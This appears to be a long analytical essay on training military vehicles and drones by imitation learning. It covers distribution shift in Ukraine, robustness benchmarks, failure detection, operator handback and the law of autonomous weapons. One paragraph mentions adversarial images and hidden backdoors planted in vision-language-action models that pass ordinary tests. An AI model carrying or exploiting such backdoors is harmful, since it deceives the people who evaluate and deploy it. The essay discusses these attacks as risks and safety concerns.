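Yurkovich also describes an earlier experiment by Gutzwiller and Reeder, in which participants compared search plans from software trained with a person's help and software trained without human involvement. They chose the human-trained plans more often but gave them lower trust scores. Yurkovich suggests that participants trusted these plans less because somebody else's habits had shaped them. If he is right, a soldier who takes over a vehicle trained by a colleague may trust its behaviour less than a standard product's.

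Neither experiment shows whether people trust a good copy more than a bad one. Researchers could test this by giving some Marines a vehicle that had learned well from them and others a vehicle that had learned badly, without telling them which they had, and measuring how soon each group took back control.

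## New conditions, an adapting enemy, and handing back control

A policy that copies an experienced driver perfectly can still get its vehicle destroyed if the war has changed since she recorded her trips. In autumn 2025, Russian crews in eastern Ukraine had good reason to drive in fog, because most Ukrainian drones carried daylight cameras. For a few weeks armoured vehicles could advance under its cover, most notably into Pokrovsk in early November, according to the think tank CEPA. Ukraine then fitted many of its small drones with thermal cameras, which detect a vehicle's heat through fog. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the year. CEPA attributes the drop to the new cameras, though other factors may have contributed.

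If engineers had cloned those Russian crews' behaviour from recordings made in early November, the policy would have learned to set off when the fog came down and would have kept doing so in December. This is external shift, which, unlike self-induced shift, does not depend on copying errors. The εT² bound limits how much worse the policy performs than the expert under the same conditions. With an error rate of zero, the two perform equally well, but if acting as the expert did in November becomes more dangerous, a perfect copy faces the same increase in danger. The expert's corrections help only if she gives them after the change and has adapted to it herself.

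Some external shifts leave the view looking familiar. A late snowfall changes what the camera records, which statisticians call covariate shift. The thermal cameras changed the right response to a view but not the view itself, which is called concept shift. The Russian driver could not have told from looking at a foggy road in December that the fog no longer hid her.

### How long a demonstration stays useful

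The two sides in Ukraine develop new drones and defences against them on a cycle of two weeks to three months, according to an analyst cited by CEPA. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) warns that tactical lessons can become outdated within weeks, and divides the development of front-line drones between 2022 and 2025 into eight phases. During 2023, for example, jammers shrank from truck-mounted systems to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms that a soldier can carry. Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable followed in 2024. Those jammers don't work against them, but the cable makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to control. A policy cloned from pilots of radio-controlled drones would therefore have learned the wrong control inputs for a fibre-optic drone, and perhaps a habit of avoiding jammers that cannot affect it.

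*From Shahed to Geran*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces similar changes to a single weapon, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone. Its satellite-navigation antenna had four elements in mid-2023, eight by January 2025 and 16 by March 2025, which made it steadily harder to jam. In summer 2025 Russia began adding radios that let an operator redirect the drone in flight, whereas earlier ones followed a preset route. A jet-powered version reached 300 miles per hour, twice the previous top speed. Suppose a policy had learned to imitate air-defence crews who usually waited 45 seconds before firing at the propeller-driven drone. That drone takes 75 seconds to cross five kilometres of defended airspace at top speed, but the jet-powered version takes only 37, so the policy would fire after it had left.

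Engineers also need time to record operators, clean the data, and train and test a policy. Suppose this takes five weeks. If the relevant tactics change every three months, the policy is up to date for about eight weeks. If tactics change every two weeks, it is out of date before its first mission. Phachulia (2026) writes in *Innovation Under Fire* that the war has compressed development cycles from years to weeks or even days. Retraining at that pace would keep a policy more current but leave very little time for closed-loop tests.

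A large archive doesn't solve the problem, because most of it is old. If crews have recorded at a steady rate for four years and tactics last three months, only about 6 per cent of the archive shows current tactics, so outdated tactics would dominate training. Engineers can give the recent recordings more weight, but the policy then learns its tactics from a small data set.

Recordings of vehicle control probably go out of date more slowly than recordings of tactics. A loaded truck slides in mud much as it did in 2022, so a demonstration of how to steer out of a skid may be useful for years. But a single recording contains both the steering and the tactics used at the time, and the loss function doesn't separate them.

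A human driver can adapt in a minute if told at the morning briefing that the enemy now has thermal cameras. In principle, engineers could give a vision-language-action model the same warning as a written instruction. Recent tests give some reason to doubt that the instruction would have much effect.

### What robustness tests measured

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects according to written instructions. Models trained by imitation often succeed in more than 90 per cent of attempts. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks except for very small shifts in the objects' positions. High scores may therefore show only that a model has memorised the scenes.

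*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing one condition at a time. The table shows success rates (%) for three of them.

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2 | 97.1 | 95.2 |
| Camera position or angle | 15.8 | 59.7 | 4.3 |
| Starting position of the arm | 6.6 | 37.2 | 50.3 |
| Lighting | 79.6 | 85.8 | 59.1 |
| Background | 78.5 | 92.4 | 80.0 |
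| Image noise or blur | 79.4 | 76.7 | 25.3 |
| Objects added or moved | 70.4 | 77.1 | 34.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0 | 81.5 | 71.8 |

Moving the camera or the arm lowered success rates much more than changing the background did. This matters for military vehicles, because a camera may sit half a metre higher on a new truck than on the one used for the recordings. A second viewpoint helped OpenVLA-OFT, which also receives images from a camera on the robot's wrist. A version without the wrist images succeeded only 16.8 per cent of the time when the main camera was moved.

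The models seem to tolerate new wording fairly well, but tests by Fei and colleagues suggest this is because they largely ignore the instruction. When OpenVLA-OFT was given a blank instruction, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When it was asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object. Zhou and colleagues got nearly the same movement from a model after replacing its instruction with random letters. When they removed the bottle it was supposed to pick up, the arm reached for the usual spot and grasped the air. A model like this would probably keep driving into the fog regardless of its written orders.

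Objects in new places caused the most complete failures. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the success rates of two models, OpenVLA and π0, fell from over 90 per cent to zero on one group of tasks. Fei and colleagues also tested pairs of changes and found that two changes together did more harm than their separate effects would predict. New terrain, weather and equipment are likely to arrive together in a war.

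The newest of these tests, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), is broader. It subjected seven models to 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths, in 93,800 simulated runs. Success rates were 79 to 97 per cent without disturbance and 40 to 63 per cent with it. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm, cutting success to about a third of the normal rate on average. Success fell to 48 per cent of the normal rate when commands were delayed and to 70 per cent of it when some were lost.

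All three tests used simulated arms at a table, so there is no reason to expect a supply vehicle's score to fall by the same number of percentage points. The tests were closed-loop, so the drops also include errors the models made after the first disturbance had disrupted them. For vehicles too, a score from familiar conditions probably predicts very little about performance in unfamiliar ones.

### How much varied data can repair

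These failures result partly from narrow training data, and more varied data reduces them. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful runs with varied scenes and used them to train OpenVLA-OFT further. Its overall success rate under changed conditions rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent. With the camera moved, the rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, but with a new starting position for the arm, it rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent.

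Broader pretraining also seems to help. Zhou and colleagues tested π0.5, a successor to π0 with more diverse training data. When they moved the objects, it still scored 38 per cent on the group of tasks where the other two models scored zero. It also had the highest success rate under disturbance in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

Changing the model's design can help where data does not. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that expresses its movements relative to the scene instead of in fixed coordinates. It scored 66 per cent with new starting positions, 69.7 per cent with the camera moved and 98.3 per cent with new lighting, so the low scores of 2025 no longer represent the best methods. Progress is uneven, however. The method in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) made a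 model much less sensitive to visual changes, but the model remained weak with language and starting positions.

Fei and colleagues generated their extra training data with the same software that produced the test variations. Their result shows that engineers can prepare a model for kinds of change they have thought of. This helps with mud, dusk and a camera on a taller truck, which engineers can list in advance, but much less with a weapon the enemy has not yet built.

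### An enemy who looks for the weak spot

An average success rate is a reasonable guide if conditions vary by chance, but a poor one if an enemy chooses them. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded in 63 per cent of disturbed runs on average, but in only about one in 200 with the strongest motion blur. An enemy who had discovered this weakness and could cause the blur would do so every time, whereas chance would produce it only now and then.

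An enemy can wait for bad conditions instead of creating them, as Russian commanders could with fog. It can also look for weaknesses systematically. In November 2023, a Geran drone was found with a mobile-phone modem taped to it. Ukrainian analysts thought the modem was meant to report the drone's position, so that a lost signal would show the Russians where air defences were and later drones could fly around them. The same approach would work against a defence run by a cloned policy, since the enemy would learn something from each drone that got through about what the policy handles badly.

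A trick that fools one drone is likely to fool every drone that runs the same policy, whereas a trick that fools one human pilot may not fool another. Enemy units would also share such a trick quickly. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* reports that Russia has become more systematic about recording improved tactics and distributing them along the whole front.

The disturbances in the LIBERO tests imitate accidents, so they probably understate what deliberate interference could do. Researchers have reported that deliberately altered images can reduce a vision-language-action model's success on simulated tasks by up to 100 per cent. Others have planted hidden faults in such models during training. These attacks succeeded in nearly every attempt but hardly changed scores on ordinary tests, so a buyer who checked only those scores would miss the faults.

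Combat footage is particularly vulnerable to manipulation because the enemy appears in it. An enemy who expects the footage to be used to train a policy can behave misleadingly on camera. Engineers can record where each video came from and limit who may edit it, but neither measure detects staged behavior in an unaltered video.

### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

No training set can cover every situation, so a safer system would detect unfamiliar ones and request help. One way is to train several networks and measure how much their outputs differ, as Kelly and colleagues did with their car. The networks all fit the recordings, so their outputs tend to match on familiar views, but training doesn't force them to match on unfamiliar ones.

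Another way is to measure how far the current situation is from normal. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) gives a typical design. The detector scores the last few observations and actions by how much they differ from successful runs. Engineers use successful runs to set a threshold, and a score above it raises an alarm.

An unfamiliar view doesn't always lead to failure, so a detector that reacts to every one will raise many false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) therefore looks for several unfamiliar observations in a row, combined with uncertainty about what to do next. The spread of proposed actions can be a misleading measure of that uncertainty. At the burnt-out lorry, a good policy may propose both 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right, and it is no less reliable for having both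 options. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) instead checks whether the policy's actions stay consistent and whether the task is making progress, which can catch failures that begin in a normal scene.

None of these methods would have stopped the vehicle that set off in the December fog. The view was familiar, all the networks would have produced similar outputs, and the drive would have gone well until the drone arrived. Only information from outside the vehicle, such as reports of that week's losses, could have revealed the change. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that unfamiliarity is poorly defined unless engineers first assume what kind of change to expect.

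### Asking the demonstrator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, turned disagreement into a precise rule for when to ask. At each decision their program does the following:

1. It weights a large set of candidate models of the demonstrator by how well each has predicted her choices so far.
2. It keeps the leading models. A model stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number set in advance.
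3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any leading model gives.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and asks the demonstrator with whatever probability is left over.

Suppose three leading models predict, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, that the driver would cross the bridge rather than turn back. The vehicle takes each action with the lowest probability that any model gives it, so it crosses 30 per cent of the time, turns back 10 per cent and asks the remaining 60 per cent. At the lorry, all three models might agree that she goes left half the time and right half the time. The lowest probabilities are then 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1, so the vehicle never asks. Under this rule, the vehicle asks when the program can't yet predict the expert, but not merely because her choices vary.

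Cohen and colleagues prove that requests become rarer over time. They also prove a limit on how likely an event can be with the program in charge if it would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. Unlike earlier theory, neither result requires the world to restart after a failure, which suits war, where losses such as a destroyed truck are permanent. However, the limit is loose and may tighten only very slowly as the event becomes rarer under the demonstrator.

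The second result also holds only while the correct model is among the leading ones. The chance that it always stays there is at least 1 − α/w, where w is the correct model's starting weight. If w is one in 1,000 and α is one in 100,000, the chance is at least 99 per cent. Making α ten times smaller raises this to 99.9 per cent but also multiplies the theoretical limit on requests by 1,000.

Far fewer requests may be enough in practice. In a toy example, the program started with about half a million candidate models and learned to imitate a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients. It requested help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client ever left. No client needed a restaurant on most of those steps, so the program faced about 12,300 real choices and requested help with around 4 per cent of them.

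The proofs depend on conditions that rarely hold on a battlefield. The correct model of the demonstrator must be among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. Somebody has to choose α without knowing w. The limit on unlikely events also requires that an action has the same effect whether the program or the demonstrator chose it, and that asking the demonstrator has no side effects. But a radio request can reveal the vehicle's position, which may bring on an attack. The guarantee is only relative to the demonstrator, so if she would have driven into the December fog, the program may do so too.

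### What the operator receives

A detector for unfamiliar situations can sound accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because such situations are rare. Suppose a vehicle makes 1,000 tactical decisions, 20 of them in unfamiliar situations. If its detector catches 90 per cent of those 20 and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of the other 980, it produces 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

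| | Unfamiliar | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands back control | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Acts alone | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The vehicle hands back control 67 times, and only 18 of those requests, or 27 per cent, are justified. If each request takes the operator 30 seconds, she spends about 34 minutes answering them, with more than 24 of those minutes going to false alarms. With five such vehicles she would receive 335 requests and might well start approving them without looking.

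Engineers can raise the threshold so that the operator receives fewer requests, but the vehicle will then miss more of the situations that matter. If false alarms fell to 1 per cent and the detection rate to 60 per cent, she would receive about 22 requests, and the vehicle would act alone in eight unfamiliar situations instead of two. An alarm is also useless if it comes after the vehicle has driven into a ditch, so *Progress Probes P²* (2026) judges a detector by how early it raises the alarm as well as by how often it is wrong.

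The threshold should depend on what each kind of mistake costs, as Canal and colleagues argue. Let p be the probability that the policy's action is right, C the cost of a wrong action and D the cost of stopping to ask. The vehicle should act alone if

(1 − p) × C < D, that is, if p > 1 − D/C

If a wrong turn is 20 times as bad as a delay, the vehicle needs to be more than 95 per cent sure. If shooting the wrong person is 1,000 times as bad, it needs to be more than 99.9 per cent sure, and somebody has to have chosen that ratio. The formula also works only if p is accurate. Engineers usually check p on past recordings, so it is least reliable in new conditions, when the vehicle most needs it.

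The 90 per cent detection rate is also likely to fall against an enemy. It is an average over the situations the engineers tested, and an enemy will look for the ones the detector misses. The enemy can also set off false alarms on purpose to swamp the operator or stop a convoy.

### When nobody answers

An autonomous system can hand back control only if an operator is available to take it. AI guidance lets Ukrainian drones keep flying through jamming, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, but a jammer can still stop them from sending a question to an operator.

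A trial can easily leave this problem out, as a Swedish test did in January 2026. A small drone from BAE Systems Bofors found several objects on a snowy range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. The link worked throughout, and the standby pilot never had to step in. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* points out that the test doesn't show how such a drone would decide after jamming cut its link.

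Jamming also tends to come when the vehicle most needs its operator. If the link failed at random 10 per cent of the time, the vehicle in the example would lose about two of its 18 justified requests. But an enemy who has prepared a surprise will probably jam the same area, and could then block all 18.

When no answer comes, the vehicle needs a default action. If the default is to carry on, the 67 alarms have no effect, including the 18 raised in unfamiliar situations. If the default is to stop and wait, the vehicle may never arrive. Assuming that false alarms are independent and have a 5 per cent chance of occurring at each familiar decision, the chance of getting through 100 such decisions without one is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent. A commander whose trucks keep stopping under fire will be tempted to change the default to carrying on.

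There are options between carrying on as normal and refusing to act. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) proposes that a robot spend more time reasoning about partly unfamiliar situations and refuse to act only in the most unfamiliar ones. A supply vehicle could slow down for a second look, return to the last place where it had a signal, or wait under trees. Engineers can also set a different default for each kind of decision, so that a drone that loses its link keeps flying but does not choose a new target. Kostiuk and colleagues report that most front-line AI in Ukraine performs narrow tasks such as guiding a drone over the last stretch of its flight. For a drone at that stage, carrying on usually means finishing an attack that a pilot has already begun.

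Imitation learning offers little help in choosing what a system should do by default when it loses its link to the operator, because recordings of remote operators usually stop at that point. Somebody has to write the rule by hand before the mission, for situations nobody has encountered yet.

The enemy can also learn the rule a drone follows when it is jammed. If the drone always holds fire, the enemy can protect a target by placing a jammer next to it. A drone that always attacks removes that protection, but it will also attack a farmer's tractor that it has mistaken for a rocket launcher.

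## Whether copied decisions count as human judgement in law and policy

An armed drone that has lost its radio link may attack without anyone's approval. If its control policy was trained on soldiers' recorded demonstrations, its maker could argue that the decision is still a human one, made earlier by those soldiers. The usual definitions of an autonomous weapon give this argument little support, because they depend on what people do after launching the weapon.

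The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, counts a weapon as autonomous if it picks a target and attacks it without a person stepping in. The user does not choose or know the specific target, or exactly when and where the strike will happen, as Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explains. The American definition is almost the same. Neither definition covers how engineers made the software. A drone that picks and attacks targets on its own is therefore an autonomous weapon, whether it chooses exactly as 500 experienced pilots did or follows a hand-written script.

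### What the American and British rules require

Autonomous weapons are not illegal as such. The main American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 ("Autonomy in Weapon Systems"), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department's 2023 update also clarified which autonomous weapons need an additional senior review before formal development and again before fielding.

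Nobody has formally defined "appropriate levels". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that the standard does not require constant control, and that American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. But the directive does specify that the judgement must be that of commanders and operators. A pilot who recorded demonstrations two years ago is neither the commander nor the operator of today's attack, so her recordings do not satisfy the standard by themselves, though they may give the commander a reason to trust the drone.

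A military can use a policy that is able to choose targets without authorising it to do so. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone but leave the final decision to an operator. A cloned policy could likewise recommend targets for a person to accept or reject.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but there was no public sign of a new version by late November. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary that a rushed update might shorten testing or reduce human judgement. He listed safeguards he wanted to keep, including limits on where a weapon operates and a way to end its use.

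The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it, and says future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true because the doctrine describes the future and the official described current practice. A Senate panel has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* links them to unease about the administration's changes.

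Britain's defence ministry promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, considers this closely related to the American wording and to NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", because all three rest on the same law of war and differ mainly in procedure and training. Like the American wording, the British phrase sets no minimum level of human involvement. Neither rules out a cloned policy or specifies how much a commander must know about the demonstrations used to train it.

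### The negotiations in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 12 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In early September 2026, an expert group agreed on a text that describes these weapons and the limits that should apply to them. It left open whether the limits would be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

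Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls the text, which covers human control both before and during use, a good start. But he objects that once jamming cuts the link, only what people did before launch can matter for liability, and that the text gives no responsibility to the companies that build the systems.

The convention's Review Conference met from 16 to 20 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports. Decisions require consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed treaty negotiations but did not get them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

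The compromise gives the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the others. A weapon controlled by a policy cloned from demonstrations could fall under the ban on unpredictable weapons, because its behaviour is hard to predict in situations the recordings barely cover.

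### What a demonstration can teach about the law

Existing law applies to these weapons whatever the outcome of the talks in Geneva. The rule of distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects, and to spare civilians and anyone who has surrendered. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as checking the target and calling off the attack if the situation changes.

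Demonstrations can teach the parts of distinction that depend on appearance. A rocket launcher looks much the same from month to month, so labelled recordings are good training data for recognising it. But a person's or object's status often depends on facts that an image doesn't show. A lorry that carried shells on Monday may carry a family on Tuesday, and a school can be a military target while soldiers fire from it and regain its protection after they leave. Surrender is sometimes visible, but few recordings are likely to show it.

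Proportionality combines two forecasts and a comparison. The forecast of civilian harm depends on things like the size of the blast, the strength of the walls and the number of people nearby. Software can learn some of this, but it learns better from weapon tests and surveys of past strikes than from operators' decisions, because if an operator underestimated the harm, software that copies the decision repeats the mistake.

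Each strike needs a new forecast of military advantage. Suppose six civilians work at a fuel depot. On Monday an enemy brigade is about to refuel there, and destroying the depot would stop its attack. By Tuesday the brigade has filled its tanks and left, so a strike would bring much less military advantage. The depot and the six workers look the same from the air on both days, so nothing in the aerial view would lead a policy trained on Monday's strike to withhold one on Tuesday.

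Weighing expected civilian harm against military gain is the part that most resembles judgement, because the law does not define "excessive" numerically. Recordings might show roughly how much harm officers will accept. If they accepted an attack with two expected civilian deaths and refused one with ten, for a similar military gain, their limit lies between two and ten. More recordings would narrow that range, but would still show only what those officers tolerated. A group of commanders could apply the same limit consistently and still fail the legal test, which is what a reasonable commander would have done.

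### Judging before launch or judging the attack

Armies already use weapons that rely on decisions made before launch. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s. A commander who sends it into an area where only the enemy operates such radars has made a judgement about the attack, although nobody picks the individual radar. The commander may have maps, legal advice and time to think before launch. The law requires care from those who plan an attack and does not explicitly require anyone to watch the target at the last moment.

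Approval of each attack can be much hastier. The Cove describes an imagined officer who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's software recommends with a confidence score of 0.94. The legal adviser gets 30 of those seconds. Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on some recommendations from a system called Lavender, although the Israeli military disputes this and says its systems only assist human analysts. A person who approves a strike after 20 seconds has taken part in the attack but may have exercised very little judgement.

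Advance judgement is easiest to defend when the limits on the mission leave almost nothing for the machine to decide. About two years ago, a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants in a field near Bakhmut. Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes a Ukrainian drone maker describing the method: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The method depends on there being no civilians in the chosen area. Even then, a soldier in the field may try to surrender after the launch, and restricting the area of attack does not address that.

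The longer the delay, the weaker the commander's judgement becomes. In a Just Security scenario, a brigade launches a swarm at a particular formation of tanks, spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be 10 kilometres away in any direction, so the drones might have to search 314 square kilometres, including any villages and tractors in that area. They would be hunting individual vehicles, although the commander approved an attack on a formation.

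Civilians can also enter the target area during the weapon's flight. If a civilian vehicle enters once an hour on average, at random times, the chance that at least one arrives during a two-minute flight is about 3 per cent. During a 20-minute flight it is 28 per cent. A commander can reasonably answer for a 3 per cent risk in some attacks, but a 28 per cent risk is a strong reason to want someone watching the target as the weapon arrives, or at least a reliable way to call off the attack.

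Mission limits and demonstrations are both forms of advance judgement, but mission limits are the better form. A commander who confines a drone to one field for ten minutes judges that attack using current information. The pilot whose recordings trained the drone judged earlier attacks, possibly in another country, against an enemy who has since changed equipment. Her skill can make the drone better at telling a tank from a tractor, but she cannot have decided whether to attack a field she did not know about.

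Comparing a cloned policy with a trained soldier supports the stricter view, that copied decisions do not count as human judgement. Soldiers also act on what instructors taught them years ago, and nobody concludes that the instructors made the decision. A trained soldier still assesses the case in front of him, can refuse to fire and can face a court if he should have refused. When a cloned policy acts, no person applies the training to the case.

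### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. The drones had cameras but no radio link to an operator. According to Hindustan Times' summary of a New York Times investigation, the software on one drone selected its target, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, struck the side of an apartment building and blew up close to people who had taken shelter there. Three people died of their injuries: Oleksiy Svirin, 41, Roman Karpiy, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, a student aged 19.

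Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. Investigators could establish much of what happened because the drone's small commercial computer was not encrypted. They read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that specified what to attack.

No published account shows that anyone trained this drone by imitation. The reports describe software that recognises a type of object, which needs labelled pictures rather than recordings of pilots. The strike still shows what is at stake when no person picks the target. A pilot watching the video might have seen the apartment building in time and turned away, or might have made the same mistake. A policy cloned from excellent pilots would not have given any person the chance to make that decision.

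Before launch, however, people had chosen a petrol station inside a city, accepted the risk of a miss and decided to send the drones without a way to recall them. The commander of the city's air defences said machines were deciding to strike, which is true of the final target. But attributing the whole attack to the machine would understate those people's responsibility.

The same airframe, camera and computer can also support more limited autonomy, in which an operator picks the target and the software only follows it for the last few seconds. Both armies use this routinely. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human decides to use the technology. A human could make that decision without choosing each target, so the assurance is weaker than it may seem. To tell the difference, an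 inspector would have to examine the software, which may survive only in the wreckage after a strike.

### Setting the values by hand

In 2026, David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed putting human values into a machine explicitly, as six weighted variables, instead of having the machine copy them from people's decisions.

People can argue about explicit weights before anyone gets hurt. A lawyer can ask why civilian harm has such a low weight and have it changed. In a cloned policy, the same preference is spread across millions of network parameters, and the officers who supplied it may never have stated it.

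Even with explicit weights, however, someone or something still has to estimate each variable for the case at hand. At the fuel depot, a formula would lack information about the military advantage, just as a cloned policy would. A simple sum would also let a high value on one variable offset a bad value on another. If a formula adds one point per unit of military value and subtracts ten when the target is almost certainly civilian, such a target with a military value of 12 would still score 2 and pass. The law lets commanders weigh incidental harm against military advantage, but it never allows a deliberate attack on civilians, so some rules would have to be absolute limits that no score can override.

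### What tests would have to establish

Whoever sets the values, a commander can exercise judgement in advance only if she knows how the weapon will behave. The tests of its behaviour have to be closed-loop, and independent lawyers and officers should decide beforehand which outcomes would be lawful. A high rate of agreement with operators is not enough, because it comes from an open-loop test and operators can share an unlawful habit. Trust is not enough either, since the medics in DARPA's In the Moment programme preferred systems that decided as they would, whether or not those decisions were right.

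Testing how a policy handles rare cases takes far more trials than people might expect. If a policy handles n independent trials without a wrongful attack, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that it wrongly attacks fewer than one surrendering soldier in 1,000, they need about 3,000 staged surrenders without a failure. Ordinary exercises will not supply that many, because if a soldier surrenders in one encounter out of 500, 3,000 random encounters would include only about six surrenders.

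Testers should test decisions to hold fire separately and report the results alongside the rate of correct attacks, because a drone that never fires would pass the hold-fire test. One useful method is to run the same scene twice with one legally relevant fact changed. For example, a soldier keeps his rifle in one run, and in the other he drops it and raises his hands. If the policy attacks in both, it has not learned the distinction, however well it scores overall. Testers can also change something irrelevant, such as the camera's zoom, to check that the decision stays the same. Some scenes should change after the attack has begun, because the duty to take precautions includes calling off an attack.

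These results may not hold after each retraining. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially, but deciding whether a new batch of demonstrations counts as a substantial change takes judgement. The Cove raises the same question about the legal reviews Australia carries out when it acquires a weapon, and calls for a published rule for repeating them when the model is updated or retrained.

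Thorough retesting is difficult when tactics change quickly, as they can in Ukraine within two weeks. At ten minutes each, 3,000 trials take 500 hours, or almost three weeks of continuous testing. Engineers could run the trials in parallel in a simulator, but the results would hold only to the extent that simulated soldiers surrender the way real ones do. An army could reduce the work by keeping the target-selection software fixed and retraining only the driving software, but changing how the drone approaches a target also changes what its camera sees.

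Current practice falls well short of this. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and officials on four said their system's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey did not single out imitation learning. But without monitoring, nobody will notice when a cloned policy's demonstrations go out of date.

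### Demonstrator, developer and commander

If a cloned policy kills a farmer, the people who gave the demonstrations have the weakest connection to his death. They did not choose the attack, and engineers may have combined their recordings with thousands of others. Blaming them would also give operators good reason to stop recording honest demonstrations, since they would expect to answer for every future copy of their decisions. Someone who deliberately recorded unlawful attacks as examples to follow would be an exception.

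Developers have more control. They decide which recordings to keep, what the policy receives as input, what confidence threshold it must meet before acting and what it does when it loses its link. If they delete every example of restraint to save storage, they are responsible, not the pilots, when the policy fires too readily as a result. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore wants companies to be liable for what they build. But armies often supply the recordings and set the requirements, so a company could reply that it copied what the customer gave it.

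Commanders decide where and against whom to use the weapon, and most armed forces leave the responsibility with them. Chinese military writing takes the same position. This makes sense however well machines decide, because an army can retrain or scrap a learned policy but cannot put it on trial, and the policy has nothing to lose if it is wrong.

A commander who is formally responsible may still not be convicted. International criminal law generally requires intent and knowledge, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that courts are unlikely to convict a commander whose drone killed people unforeseeably after it lost contact. The commander at Zaporizhzhia chose a kind of target but did not choose the three people who died. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's proposal includes enforceable duties for the states that field such weapons, which would not depend on proving what one officer knew or intended.

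Calling human control in jammed missions an illusion may go too far, because a commander still controls the area, the time and the type of target. What the commander could have foreseen depends partly on the test results. If tests showed that the policy often mistakes buses for troop carriers, and she launched it beside a bus route, she cannot plausibly call a strike on a bus unforeseeable. If nobody tested it on buses, she can say she did not know, and the developer can say that nobody asked. Armies that want someone to be accountable for these weapons should therefore give commanders the test results, including the failures, and record that they received them.
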